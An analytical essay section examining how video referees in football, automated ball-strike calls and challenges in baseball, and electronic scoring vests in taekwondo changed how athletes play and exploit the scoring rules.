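Germany, Italy and Portugal introduced video assistant referees (VAR) in their top divisions in 2017/18. Players from those leagues then committed 15–20% fewer fouls in European competitions than before, relative to players from other leagues. The estimated fall was 0.13 fouls per player per match for those who had played at least one match with VAR, and 0.21 for those who had played at least 20. Penalty fouls also fell, but only among players with at least 20 VAR matches.

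This is arguably the study's best evidence that players changed their behaviour, although it is not strong. The first estimate only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only three countries had adopted VAR, so any other change in how their clubs played in Europe that season would show up as an effect of VAR.

If the effect is real, players did not simply recalculate the chance of punishment before each match. Trestcov suggests that switching between a careful and an aggressive style may be hard, so a player who needs the careful style every weekend keeps it in midweek. Alternatively, one match may be too short to readjust. Players may still be calculating in either case, because sticking with one style can be sensible when switching is hard. But both explanations mean that a detector can affect behaviour in places it doesn't cover, at least for a while.

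### Fewer fouls in other leagues

In several studies, referees gave fewer fouls after VAR was introduced. Lago-Peñas, Rey and Kalén (2019), in *How does Video Assistant Referee (VAR) modify the game in elite soccer?*, compared 1,024 matches in Italy and Germany from the seasons before and after VAR's introduction. Fouls, offsides and yellow cards fell, while penalties and red cards did not change significantly. Their German matches overlap with Trestcov's, so the two studies are not fully independent.

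*Evaluating the Impact of Video Assistant Referee Implementation in Football* (Akdağ, Işın and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, with 2,636 Turkish Super League matches from four seasons without VAR and four with it. Fouls dropped from 31.8 per match without VAR to 26.2 with it. They also fell from 27.6 in the first VAR season to 24.4 in the fourth, which would fit with players gradually adapting. Penalties rose from 0.32 to 0.42 per match.

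Referees gave five or six fewer fouls per match, a fall almost too large for VAR to explain, because nearly all fouls are of a kind that VAR never reviews. The study had no comparison league, so it cannot rule out a general change in playing style or refereeing. The pandemic also meant that many matches in the VAR seasons took place without spectators. *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction of home advantages and referee bias?*, which covers the same league, excluded 492 matches for this reason, more than a third of the 1,412 VAR matches that Akdağ and colleagues analysed.

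Kubayi (2026), in *The influence of the video assistant referee*, also found fewer fouls after VAR arrived at the Africa Cup of Nations, using a similar before-and-after comparison. *Meta-analysis of the effects of VAR on goals scored and home advantage* (Rogerson and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing number of studies that compare the season before VAR with the season after it. Such comparisons can show that the game changed around the time VAR was introduced, but not that VAR caused the change.

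### More penalties and cards in England

Evidence from English football seems to show the opposite. *When technology meets judgment* (Johansen, Byrkjedal and colleagues, 2026) compared the Premier League, which adopted VAR in 2019/20, with the second-tier Championship, which had not. It used 2018/19 as the pre-VAR season and 2023/24 as the post-VAR season.

| Per match | Premier League | Championship | Difference between the changes |
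|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Penalties | 0.27 to 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.18 | +0.07 |
| Red cards | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.10 | +0.07 |
| Yellow cards | 3.21 to 4.20 | 3.44 to 4.06 | +0.37 |

Penalties in the Premier League hardly changed. Most of the apparent increase comes from the fall in the Championship, and the result assumes that Premier League penalties would have fallen as much without VAR. Yellow cards rose steeply in both divisions, so something other than VAR must have caused much of that rise. Johansen and colleagues treat the yellow-card result as exploratory because the trends in the two divisions already differed before VAR.

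Their margins of error also seem much too small. They report a standard error of 0.0068 for penalties, which is the result of treating the spread they report within each division, 0.05 to 0.08, as the spread between individual matches. But those figures are probably the spread between teams' season averages, since single matches vary far more. In the Turkish league, the spread between matches was about 0.6 penalties. A realistic standard error for the English comparison is about 0.05, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.07. The differences for cards would be borderline significant.

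Simão compared the same two divisions over ten seasons, from 2014/15 to 2023/24, so the result depends less on any one unusual year. Fouls fell by about 4% in the Premier League relative to the Championship, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Penalties rose, while yellow and red cards did not change significantly. The rise in penalties was concentrated in matches involving the six biggest clubs. Simão thinks referees may once have hesitated to give controversial penalties in these heavily watched matches and now feel safer doing so. If so, part of the rise reflects a change in how referees behave rather than how defenders do.

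Penalties also rose slightly in Brazil. *Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate referee bias on professional football?* (Gasparetto and Loktionov, 2023) gives averages for home and away teams that add up to 0.20 penalties per match before VAR and 0.25 with it, but neither team's rise was significant at the 5% level.

### How fouls can fall while penalties rise

More penalties do not mean that defenders are fouling more, because officials with VAR also catch more of the fouls. If VAR adds 37% to the penalties that referees correctly give, as Trestcov calculated for Germany, the recorded total changes as follows:

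| Fall in penalty fouls committed | Change in correctly awarded penalties |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | +37% |
| 10% | +23% |
| 27% | 0% |
| 32% | −7% |

Defenders have to cut their fouls by more than a quarter before penalties drop. The English difference of 0.07 is 26% of the Premier League's earlier rate. If VAR helped referees as much in England as in Germany, an increase of that size would be consistent with defenders committing about 8% fewer penalty fouls. This is only an illustration, because the German monitoring effect comes from a single season and may not apply elsewhere.

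VAR adds no ordinary fouls to the record, so the count falls if players foul even slightly less or referees let slightly more go. A league can therefore have fewer fouls and more penalties at the same time, as Turkey did and as Simão found in England.

Trestcov's deterrence estimates also use first decisions, before VAR has added anything, while the English studies count final decisions, which include VAR's additions. German players apparently took about 12 matches to adjust in the penalty area, so a study of only the first weeks would mostly detect the effect of monitoring. A study that looks five years later, as Johansen and colleagues did, also picks up other changes in the two divisions.

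Finally, video can change the standard officials apply. Johansen and colleagues cite research indicating that some referees may punish more harshly after watching slow-motion replays. Some of the extra violations called with VAR may therefore be incidents that a good referee with a perfect view would have let go. Trestcov's calculation of the 37% figure treats every decision made with VAR as correct.

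### Diving and offside

Diving, or pretending to have been fouled, is the obvious way to exploit a human referee, and VAR covers only part of it. Diving earns a yellow card, which VAR does not normally review. If a dive wins a penalty, VAR can get the penalty cancelled, and the referee can then book the diver. VAR cannot review a dive that wins an ordinary free kick in midfield. Until July 2026, it also could not review a dive that got an opponent sent off with a second yellow card.

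There is little direct evidence on whether players now dive less. Akdağ and colleagues say that earlier studies link VAR to less diving, but their own data do not include dives. Cancelled penalties are a poor measure of diving, because some of the nine that VAR cancelled in the Bundesliga's first season with VAR may have been honest mistakes about who touched the ball. Players may also have moved their dives to parts of the pitch where VAR cannot intervene, but none of these studies counted dives by location.

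Offsides are easier to count than fouls. An attacker is offside if he is nearer to the opponents' goal than both the ball and the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball to him. Offsides fell after VAR in Italy, Germany and Turkey and at the Africa Cup of Nations. But *Downtrends in Offside Offenses Among 'The Big Five' European Football Leagues* describes a ten-season decline that began in 2009/10, long before VAR. In Turkey, offsides dropped from 4.04 to 3.71 per match but then fluctuated, and there were more in the fourth season with VAR than in the first.

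Some competitions now use semi-automated offside, in which cameras track the players' bodies and the ball, and software proposes the decision to the VAR. This is closer to a machine judge than anything else in football. The offside studies above don't separate its effect from that of VAR as a whole, so they cannot show whether it has changed how attackers time their runs.

### What happened when sports added human referees

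VAR mostly adds human scrutiny, so the closest comparisons come from sports that added officials. In *Crime on the Court* (1984), McCormick and Tollison reported that moving from two referees to three in college basketball reduced the number of fouls called by about a third. An extra referee should catch more fouls, so the drop in calls suggested that players were committing far fewer.

In *Crime on the Court: A Correction*, Hutchinson and Yates (2007) found that the original figure was wrong because of a coding mistake in the data. McCormick and Tollison published corrected results, which still pointed to some deterrence, according to Janhuba and Čechová (2017) in *Criminals on the Field*.

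Ice hockey gave a different result. The National Hockey League tried out a second referee in only some games. Heckelman and Yates (2003), in *And a Hockey Game Broke Out*, found that the extra referee led to stricter enforcement but did not significantly deter players. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, also found little change in offending, but argued that the second referee had barely raised the chance of punishment, which would make the experiment a poor test of deterrence.

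American college football added an eighth official in 2014 and 2015, mainly because the game had become too fast for seven. Janhuba and Čechová found that officials then called more penalties overall, especially against the attacking team in the area where the new official stood. They also found signs that the change deterred offences with severe punishments, and limited evidence that it deterred milder ones among fairly strong teams. Penalty kicks and red cards are also severe punishments, so if VAR deters any fouls, it should deter the fouls that lead to these more than the ordinary fouls that make up most of the falling totals.

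## What did baseball players do when machines began calling balls and strikes?

Players adapted to the way balls and strikes were called. When South Korea's KBO gave every call to a machine in 2024, catchers could no longer gain strikes by framing, and pitchers threw more fastballs to the top of the strike zone, where the machine called more strikes than umpires had. MLB kept its umpires in 2026 but let players challenge their calls. Framing still worked there but was worth less, batters swung less often, and walks rose. Little of this was cheating, because no rule forbids players from benefiting from wrong calls.

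### What players gained from umpires' errors

Baseball introduced balls and strikes in 1864 to stop teams from stalling. As Wang and colleagues recount, games then ended at sundown or at a curfew, so the leading team could run out the clock by throwing unhittable pitches or refusing to swing at good ones. The new rule penalised both. Today four balls let the batter walk to first base, and three strikes put him out. The strike zone covers the pitches a batter could reasonably hit, which the rulebook defines as those between a point just below the kneecap and the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers.

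Umpires judge the strike zone in a fraction of a second, and their errors follow patterns. Framing exploits one pattern, and *The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?* (Porat-Gibsh, 2026) describes catchers who built careers on it. Pitchers exploited another by hitting the edge of the zone repeatedly until the umpire's idea of the edge moved. Frank Viola, a former major league pitcher, said in Baseball America's *Imperfections And All, Robo Umps Make Significant Impact* that if he kept hitting the low outside corner for three innings, by the fourth he would get strikes half an inch off the plate.

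Umpires' calls also varied with the count and the players' reputations. Lee and colleagues studied 4.1 million American pitches from 2015 to 2026 and found that umpires called the largest strike zone at three balls and no strikes and the smallest at no balls and two strikes. In both cases, they favored the call that would continue the batter's turn. Before 2026, batters with several All-Star selections generally faced a smaller zone than batters with none, while pitchers with several selections tended to get a larger one.

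### The machine's zone was smaller than the umpires'

The strike zone in MLB's automated ball-strike system (ABS) is 17 inches wide, the same as home plate, and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026). For a batter six feet tall, it runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the zone.

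Umpires had been calling a larger strike zone than the machine's. Lee and colleagues looked at four-seam fastballs, the standard straight fastball, that passed within three inches of the machine's boundary. From 2015 to 2025, umpires called strikes on 42% of those outside the boundary but balls on only 15% of those inside it. The extra strikes were mostly below the zone or on the side away from the batter. Not all of these calls were mistakes at the time, because the machine's zone was not yet official. An MLB official told Wang and colleagues that the chosen zone was slightly smaller than the one umpires called and had slightly reduced strikeouts in testing.

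Korea chose a bigger strike zone than MLB's. *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball Strike System in Professional Baseball* (Lee, Han and Ko, 2024) reports that the Korean zone is 47.18 centimetres (18.6 inches) wide and extends from 27.64% to 56.35% of the batter's height. For a batter 180 centimetres tall, the top is about five centimetres higher than MLB's. Differences between the two leagues may therefore come from the zones as well as from the choice between full automation and challenges.

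### Pitches that were strikes only by the letter

The Atlantic League, an independent American league that tests rules for MLB, was the first to use the machine in official games. In 2019 a radar there tracked each pitch and sent the call to the umpire's earpiece. Sports Business Daily described a strikeout in that year's All-Star Game on a pitch caught barely above the ground. The batter looked back in disbelief, and the umpire pointed to his ear. The umpire said afterwards that he would have called it a ball, but the top of the ball had touched the bottom of the zone on its way down. Players also complained about curveballs that clipped the zone in the same way.

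High pitches caused more trouble. The rulebook strike zone reached higher than the one umpires usually called, so the machine called strikes on pitches that batters could hardly hit. The league lowered the top of the zone after five or six days, according to a team manager quoted by Baseball America. In one game that July, the pitcher Michael Bowden threw a fastball so high that the catcher had to lift his glove above his eyes, and the machine called it a strike. Bowden threw to the same place for a second strike, then slightly higher, and the batter swung and missed.

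Power pitchers gained most from this. Viola, by then coaching in the league, thought the machine helped anyone who could throw a high fastball at 95 miles per hour or more, while pitchers who relied on the outside edge lost the extra half inch. "TrackMan won't give that to you," he said of the radar. He believed that he and the famous control pitchers Greg Maddux and Tom Glavine would not have had their careers under it. These are impressions from the first few weeks, unsupported by pitch data, but they agree with the accounts of players and the umpire at the All-Star Game, who described the machine's zone as narrower and taller.

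Hitters soon learned to swing at high pitches. The exact boundary of the strike zone was harder to learn because it varied from batter to batter and the league did not give teams the tracking data.

MLB later tested both full automation and a challenge system in Triple-A, the highest minor league. According to Sox Machine's *MLB's ABS challenge system should reduce strike zone headaches* (2025), full automation kept producing either more walks or more strikeouts, depending on the strike zone used, and games ran longer either way.

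### In Korea, pitchers adjusted before batters

The best evidence on full automation comes from Lee, Han and Ko, who compared KBO pitches thrown under human umpires from 2021 to 2023 with those thrown under the machine in 2024, up to early July. They examined strips three inches wide on either side of the zone's edges.

| Location of pitch | Called strikes, 2023 | Called strikes, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
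| Just inside the top | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| Just inside the bottom | 54.4% | 68.8% |
| Just below the bottom | 10.5% | 0.6% |

Some of the high pitches that the study counted as strikes were outside the machine's zone, so the machine missed fewer than a fifth of the high strikes. The study used one zone, based on a batter of average height, while the machine adjusts its zone to each batter and also requires the ball to pass through a second plane at the back of the plate.

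Curveballs gained the most at the top of the zone, where the share called strikes rose from 46% to 85%. Forkballs, which also drop sharply, gained even more on the side nearest the batter, where the share called strikes rose from 54% to 98% for right-handed batters. Umpires apparently judged these pitches partly by where they ended up, while the machine uses only where they crossed the plate.

Pitchers began to use the new zone within months. With two balls and two strikes, when pitchers often try for a strikeout, they threw more four-seam fastballs high and fewer fastballs and curveballs low. They also threw more sliders, which move sideways, to the left and right edges. Batters swung at pitches near the edges about as often as before, even though not swinging at a high one had become much riskier. Pitchers probably adjusted faster because they choose where to throw, while batters have to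 change a split-second habit. There was no comparison league, so some of the change in pitching may have had other causes.

Batters seem to have adapted later. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Early KBO home run derby has fans, players talking about reasons why* (2026) reported that hitters who had struggled with high breaking balls were now attacking high pitches, which are easier to hit for home runs. The home run figures only weakly support this. Preseason games averaged 1.72 home runs in 2024, 1.26 in 2025 and 1.98 in 2026, so the rate was already high in the machine's first year. The spring of 2026 was also unusually warm, and the ball travels farther in warm air.

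Full automation produces a ruling on every pitch, and teams have found ways to use this information. Lee and colleagues illustrate two methods seen at KBO games. In one, someone in the dugout holds up a board divided into nine numbered squares to show a player where a pitch crossed the zone. The other uses a hand signal to show the same thing. Korean players can therefore study the zone's boundary during the game, while Atlantic League players had to guess at it.

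### Star hitters lost an advantage

Automated ball and strike calls do not depend on who is batting. Jimin Song and Richard Paulsen of the University of Michigan compared KBO hitters before and after the league automated ball and strike calls. According to Popular Science's summary of their results, prominent hitters walked less, struck out more and reached base less often in 2024 than in 2023. Their wider hitting statistics changed less, which suggests that the calls had changed rather than the hitters' ability. Song thinks umpires had been giving famous batters favourable calls on close pitches.

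Another possible explanation is that good hitters let more close pitches go because they trust their judgment of the zone. If so, they would lose more than others when the machine began calling high strikes, even if umpires had never favoured them. The study found no matching decline among star pitchers.

Lee and colleagues tested favouritism more directly with American data by comparing calls on pitches in similar places. The gap between the strike zones faced by star batters and other batters narrowed considerably in 2026, when players could challenge calls. The gap between star pitchers and other pitchers also narrowed, though the evidence for this is weaker. Umpires still made most of the calls, so the possibility of correction, or the new zone that came with it, may have been enough to reduce the bias.

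### Ten thousand challenges

MLB players challenged 10,557 calls in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and the automated ball-strike system (ABS) overturned 5,686 of them, or 54%. The Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) gives success rates of 59% for catchers, 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers, who seldom challenged. Catchers have an advantage because they see the pitch from almost the same position as the umpire.

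Most wrong calls still stood. In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly the whole season and counted about 146 reviewable calls a game, so players challenged about 3% of them. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy ratings of 91% to 96% for individual umpires in 2025. At those rates, umpires would make 6 to 13 wrong calls a game, of which players got only 2.3 overturned. The comparison is rough because the ratings predate the new zone.

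Players often failed to challenge even clear errors. Lee and colleagues found that when a strike call was wrong by one to three inches and the team had a challenge left, batters challenged the call only 19% to 30% of the time. Catchers and pitchers challenged equally wrong ball calls 31% to 65% of the time.

It is not clear how quickly players improved. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) shows challenges rising from 3.8 a game in March to 4.6 in the first half of June, while the success rate moved between 52% and 56% without a steady trend. In the playoffs, batters won a larger share of their challenges than in the regular season, and teams challenged more often, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). Early individual records were a poor guide to full-season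 results. The Chicago catcher Carson Kelly won 21 of his first 25 challenges (84%) but finished the season at 69%.

### When is a challenge worth making?

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues compare the runs a team could gain from a challenge with the cost of losing it if the call stands. Let q be the chance that the call was wrong, G the runs the team gains by correcting it, and L the runs it can expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. A challenge is worth making when

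qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L / (G + L)

Two first-inning calls illustrate how much the value of a challenge can vary. Starling Marte took an inning-ending third strike with runners on first and second and did not challenge it. Changing the call to a ball would have loaded the bases, a difference of 0.782 expected runs. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with nobody on base, but the correction was worth only 0.032 expected runs. If a team loses 0.1 expected runs when a challenge fails, Marte should have challenged if he thought he had at least an 11% chance of winning, while Lowe needed at least a 76% chance.

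Marte's pitch was 2.43 inches outside the zone, but the researchers estimate that a batter who perceived it exactly there should have given himself only a 39% chance of winning a challenge, which was still far more than he needed to justify one. The chance was that low because most strike calls are correct and batters seem to misjudge a pitch's location by about 2.9 inches on average, compared with 1.8 inches for catchers and pitchers. These figures assume that misjudged location explains all the inconsistency in players' decisions.

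Losing a challenge matters less late in the game, when there are fewer calls left to correct, so players should accept worse odds. Figures from Baseball Reference indicate they did. Teams that still had both challenges won 60% of their challenges in the first inning but 36% in the ninth. Players also won 59% of challenges on the first pitch to a batter and 38% with three balls and two strikes, when the call decides between a walk and a strikeout.

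A high success rate can mean that a team is too cautious. By May the Boston Red Sox were among the best teams in runs gained per challenge, but they had made the fewest challenges. TSN's *What we’ve learned so far about ABS* ranked them 28th of 30 in total value compared with expectation. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues applied their rule for when to challenge to 983 games from the second half of the season. It made more challenges than the players had and succeeded at a lower rate, but recovered 18.5% more runs. The gain was only 0.084 runs a game for the two teams combined, or about seven runs per team over a full season.

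### Why did walks rise?

Batters walked in 8.4% of their plate appearances in 2025. They walked in 9.6% in the first month of the 2026 season (Fox News, 2026). The season rate was 9.4% in May and had fallen to about 9% by early July. Chicago Cubs president Jed Hoyer told TSN that the same thing had happened in the minor leagues.

Nearly all of the increase in walks must have come from calls that nobody overturned and from how players behaved. Baseball Reference's counts for the season up to mid-June imply that successful challenges gave batters 144 walks and took away 141, a net gain of only three.

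Umpires called fewer strikes. Lee and colleagues projected the trend of the previous eleven seasons into 2026 and found that the boundary between called balls and strikes had moved inward by more than the trend predicted, particularly at the bottom and on the outside. Umpires called strikes on 25% of four-seam fastballs just outside the zone, down from an earlier average of 42%, but they still wrongly called balls on 15% of those just inside it. If umpires had suddenly become better at seeing where the ball went, both kinds of error should have fallen. The boundary did get sharper, meaning that calls changed more abruptly from ball to strike across it, but only at about the old pace.

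Umpires may have been following the new, smaller zone or trying to avoid public correction. The new zone and the public corrections began on the same day, so the season's totals cannot separate their effects. Umpires did react to individual corrections. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, they called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game, but the effect was gone by their next game. Lee and colleagues also cite research on tennis, where officials made fewer mistakes on close calls after electronic review began but shifted towards calling balls in, perhaps because being overruled was unpleasant. Umpires whose calls can be challenged are arguably strategic agents too.

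Batters became more patient. They swung at 46.9% of pitches up to May, compared with 47.8% in 2025. Swinging less would add walks even if umpires had not changed how they called pitches, though batters had more reason to wait once umpires called fewer strikes. Swing rates had also been rising for several years, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal.

It is less clear how pitchers responded. The share of pitches in the zone fell from 50.6% to 47.3%, the lowest in records going back to 2008, but a smaller zone lowers that share even if pitchers keep aiming at the same spots. Houston's manager, Joe Espada, told the Associated Press that patient batters were forcing pitchers to throw in the zone more. That could help explain why walks became less frequent as the season went on, although walks often decline over a season anyway.

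The smaller zone probably started the process, as umpires applied it and batters waited for walks. The data do not show how much each contributed.

### How much of the old advantage was left?

Full automation ended framing, but the challenge system only reduced its value. TSN reported that the 30 best framers were worth 0.704 runs per 100 innings in 2025 and 0.565 in early 2026, a fall of almost 20%. For a catcher who plays 1,000 innings in a season, that is a drop from about 7.0 runs to 5.7. The real decline may have been larger, because the leaders over a short period usually include some who were just lucky.

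Batters challenge too few calls to account for all of this. Umpires were also calling fewer strikes outside the zone, so catchers had less to gain from framing. But as Sox Machine predicted before the season, many close pitches are not worth challenging, and catchers can still influence those calls. Wang and colleagues report an argument that framing might even become more important, because a convincing catch could persuade the batter as well as the umpire that the pitch was a strike.

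| Source of advantage | Full automation in Korea | Challenges in MLB |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Ended | Lost almost a fifth of its value by May |
| Widening the zone by hitting its edge | Ended | Probably weaker, as umpires call fewer strikes outside the zone |
| Star status | Star hitters walked less and struck out more | Gap between stars and others narrowed |
| Pitches that barely touch the zone | Always strikes | Strikes if the umpire says so or the catcher wins a challenge |

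None of these tactics breaks a rule. Wang and colleagues note that outsiders may regard framing as cheating, but people in baseball value it as an art. Framing games the measure because it gets the team a strike for a pitch outside the zone. A high curveball that barely touches the machine's zone may be the opposite case. It meets the definition of a strike, but batters can hardly hit it, and the zone was meant for hittable pitches. Whether throwing one counts as an exploit depends on whether the rule is the written zone or its original purpose.

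The challenge system created a new rule that players could break, which requires them to decide whether to challenge at once and without help from the dugout. TSN reported that Kansas City's manager, Matt Quatraro, went onto the field to argue that an umpire had allowed a challenge after too long a delay, and that umpiring crews differed in how much delay they accepted. A few extra seconds could give a teammate or coach time to signal the player, and the umpire, not the machine, has to notice.

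## Why did electronic scoring change the way taekwondo is fought?

Taekwondo changed because electronic vests score kicks by different criteria from the judges they replaced. Judges gave points for kicks that visibly jolted the opponent. A vest responds to contact from the right part of the foot, usually above a set force, and fighters found they could score by raising the front leg and pushing or tapping with it. Match counts show that pushing and front-leg kicks became more common. It is harder to say how much of this the vests caused, because the sport also changed its points, ring and use of video in the same years.

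### Why the sport gave up on its judges

Under the old system, judges scored a kick only if it hit the target area, made a sound and had a clear visual impact (Cho, Eom and Jang, 2020, *Comparison of Patterns of Skill Actions between Analog and Electronic Protectors*). People in the sport called this standard "trembling shock". The American coach Juan Moreno told Asia Times that when Olympic officials asked at a meeting what a point was, the taekwondo side could offer only that phrase.

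A standard this vague was easy to abuse. Moenig writes that accusations of favouritism and manipulation became a huge problem in the 1990s and early 2000s. According to Asia Times, the secretary general of the world federation admitted in 2002 that matches had been manipulated, and new judging controversies followed at the 2008 Olympics. Inverse reports that judges reversed one decision there after television replays showed that a kick had landed. The federation, now called World Taekwondo, began testing an electronic vest in 2007 and introduced it at the 2009 world championships and the 2012 Olympics.

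The vest did reduce disputes and accusations of manipulation. Even Moenig, who would like the sport to consider abolishing it, accepts this. The vest may also have removed a bias towards fighters in red, who earlier research had suggested had an advantage. Apollaro and Falcó (2021), in *When taekwondo referees see red*, found no overall link between colour and winning in 1,327 matches with electronic vests and helmets, although one colour or the other did better at some individual events.

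### What the vest measures

Fighters wear a vest containing sensors and socks fitted with magnets or electronic tags, depending on the manufacturer. *From cumulative points to the ‘Best of Three’ system* (Almeida, Aedo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early Adidas vest worked by compression and needed a much harder kick. The Daedo and KP&P systems that came to dominate the sport also detect how close the sock is to the vest.

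Some of these systems require real force. Choi, Oh and Jeon (2021), in *Adequacy of setting standards for kick impact*, analysed KP&P readings from 188 matches at the 2018 Asian Games. The KP&P system measures impact in its own units, called levels, and the federation sets a higher threshold for heavier fighters.

| Men's weight class | Level needed to score | Average level recorded |
|---|---:|---:|
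| Under 58 kg | 18 | 18.4 |
| Under 68 kg | 21 | 19.7 |
| Under 80 kg | 23 | 21.4 |
| Over 80 kg | 25 | 18.7 |

The heaviest men hit barely harder than the lightest, but their scoring threshold was seven levels higher. Experts had set the thresholds by judgment, without data on how hard fighters kick. Across all the men's classes, only 814 of 2,286 recorded impacts (36%) scored, which contradicts critics' complaint that any touch scores, at least for this vest.

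They have a better case against the Daedo system of a few years earlier. Inside Science's *Statistics and Magnetic Socks Shape Modern Taekwondo* (2013) reports that staff at USA Taekwondo, the sport's national body, tested the vest and found that it recorded a point when the magnets in the sock came within millimetres of it, so the force of the kick no longer mattered. Moenig cites a 2013 study by Ramazanoglu, which found that the Daedo vest scored "even with low impact forces".

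The American tests also examined the cut kick, in which a fighter pushes the opponent away with the sole of the front foot, much as a boxer jabs. Cut kicks that led with the ball of the foot seldom scored, while those that led with the heel scored 90% of the time. A judge looking for trembling shock would have had no reason to treat the two differently. By June 2013 a training tool based on the findings was nearly finished, and the staff hoped the team would start using it later that summer.

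Teams that can run such tests have an advantage, but a full system costs at least $2,800, according to *Design and Analysis of Electronic Head Protector for Taekwondo Sports* (2022). *Correlation analysis between biomechanical characteristics of taekwondo double roundhouse kick* describes the frustration of the many fighters who train in ordinary vests and find that kicks that work in practice do not score in competition.

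The vests also make errors unrelated to technique. In *Reliability and validity of a taekwondo electronic body protector* (2019), a pendulum struck each of a vest's 12 sections 50 times on each of two days, and the readings differed significantly between the days in nine sections. With that many strikes, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the result does not show that the errors would often change a score. But if some sections consistently read higher than others, fighters have a reason to aim at those sections. Cho and colleagues mention research suggesting that certain areas of the vest do score more easily.

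### More pushing and more kicks to the head

Cho and colleagues measured the change in technique in the most detail. They compared 55 university matches from 2011, when fighters wore ordinary vests, with 55 from 2012, when they wore electronic ones. The mix of kicks changed, though the total hardly did, going from 2,433 to 2,483.

| Kick | Share of kicks, 2011 | Share of kicks, 2012 | Scored, 2011 | Scored, 2012 |
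|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Roundhouse to the body | 56.5% | 44.7% | 39.4% | 10.7% |
| Double roundhouse to the body | 8.6% | 7.6% | 29.7% | 7.9% |
| Turning or back kick to the body | 13.5% | 8.7% | 21.6% | 7.0% |
| Pushing kick to the body | 11.1% | 19.3% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Any kick to the head | 10.4% | 19.8% | 26.2% | 12.6% |

The electronic vest made scoring harder. Judges had rewarded about a third of body kicks, while the vest registered fewer than a tenth. The success rate of the roundhouse, a kick that swings in an arc, fell by almost three quarters, but the success rate of head kicks fell by only half. Judges still scored head kicks because the helmets had no sensors yet. A head kick was now more likely to score than any kick to the body.

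It is harder to explain why fighters used pushing kicks far more often, since these were the least likely to score. One possible reason is safety, because a push keeps the opponent at a distance even when it doesn't score. Another is that most fighters had not yet learned to lead with the heel. Cho and colleagues do not name the make of vest, so it is uncertain whether doing so would have helped.

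The results also differ by weight. Among lighter fighters, head kicks rose from 6.5% of all kicks to 33.5%, but among heavier fighters they fell from 13.3% to 1.4%. The vest cannot fully explain these opposite changes. The 2011 matches came from a Korean championship and the 2012 matches from an international one, so the fighters may have had different styles. The increase in pushing kicks is more convincing because it appears in both weight groups.

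### The front leg takes over

Moenig compared four men's finals from the 2007 world championships, before the vest was introduced, with four from 2015. The average fighter threw 5.5 kicks with the front leg in 2007 and 79 in 2015. The front leg is closer to the opponent, so it can score sooner, and using it exposes the attacker to fewer counterattacks. Front-leg kicks are usually less powerful, which mattered more when judges were looking for force.

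The average number of back-leg kicks per fighter rose slightly, from 24.5 to 27, but fighters differed widely. Three of the eight finalists in 2015 threw more than 50 back-leg kicks each, while the other five threw 18 or fewer. Radik Isayev of Azerbaijan, who is over two metres tall, favoured his front leg the most, using it about 20 times as often as his back leg.

Total kicks rose from 30 to 106 per fighter. Inside Science also reported many more kicks per round by 2013, but Cho and colleagues found no such rise in their 2012 matches. The increase may have come later or mainly at the highest level. Some of it may also come from Moenig's counting method, which included kicks in which the leg never fully straightened. By 2015, fighters were holding the front leg in the air and flicking it repeatedly. With only eight fighters in each year, the exact ratios are unreliable, but a fourteenfold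 rise in front-leg kicks is too large to be explained by counting mistakes.

Critics call the new style "foot fencing". It also introduced kicks that Moenig says had no place in the judged sport. In the monkey kick, the leg swings inward and the inner edge of the foot taps the vest. This kick drew attention when an Iranian fighter used it repeatedly at the 2015 world championships. In the scorpion kick, the fighter spins backward, then kicks up to the back of the opponent's head. The monkey kick became prominent six years after the federation adopted the vest, which fits the prediction that exploits appear after a delay and then spread.

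The claim that kicks became weaker rests on judgment, because none of these counts measured force. Steven Capener, a former fighter and a scholar of the sport, told an audience in Seoul that electronic scoring had destroyed the sport's power and technique. The Canadian coach Jay Park told Asia Times that his daughter still used spinning kicks but that they had become riskier. Moreno thought people exaggerated how good the old fights were, and recalled stand-offs and frequent falls. Gary Hall, who ran the British team, thought fights in the 1980s and 1990s were more spectacular because professional Korean fighters often faced amateurs, and it is easier to land a spinning kick on somebody who cannot defend against it.

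### Points, video and the ring changed too

Rule changes probably explain much of the rise in head kicks. Cho and colleagues report that a head kick earned three points instead of one under the rules used at the 2012 Olympics. Almeida and colleagues cite a study of women's Olympic matches in which the share that opened with a 3–0 head kick rose from 0% in 2008 to 21% in 2012. If a head kick was not worth three points in 2008, the new scoring could account for part of that rise even if the women fought the same way.

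Video review made light head kicks worthwhile before helmets contained any sensors. Moenig explains that from 2009 the federation told officials to award a point for any contact between foot and head, because nobody can judge the force of a kick from a replay. The electronic helmets that followed in 2015 had thresholds so low that almost any contact scored. Both video review and sensors therefore contributed to the move to light contact.

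Turning kicks declined even though the new rules made them worth more points, so the higher points cannot explain the decline. The vest gives a plain push the same basic credit as a spinning kick, and a referee has to press a button to add the spinning kick's bonus. Fighters apparently did not think the bonus was worth the risk. This resembles the multitask model, in which rewarding one measurable quantity draws effort away from everything else.

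A smaller ring may have encouraged short front-leg kicks by bringing the fighters closer together. The federation also shortened the rounds, but that would normally reduce the number of kicks in a match. Some of the change began before the vest. Cut kicks were already popular in Korea in the late 1980s, and the American champion Steven Lopez had built his style around them by the 2004 Olympics. The vest seems to have made an existing technique much more useful for scoring.

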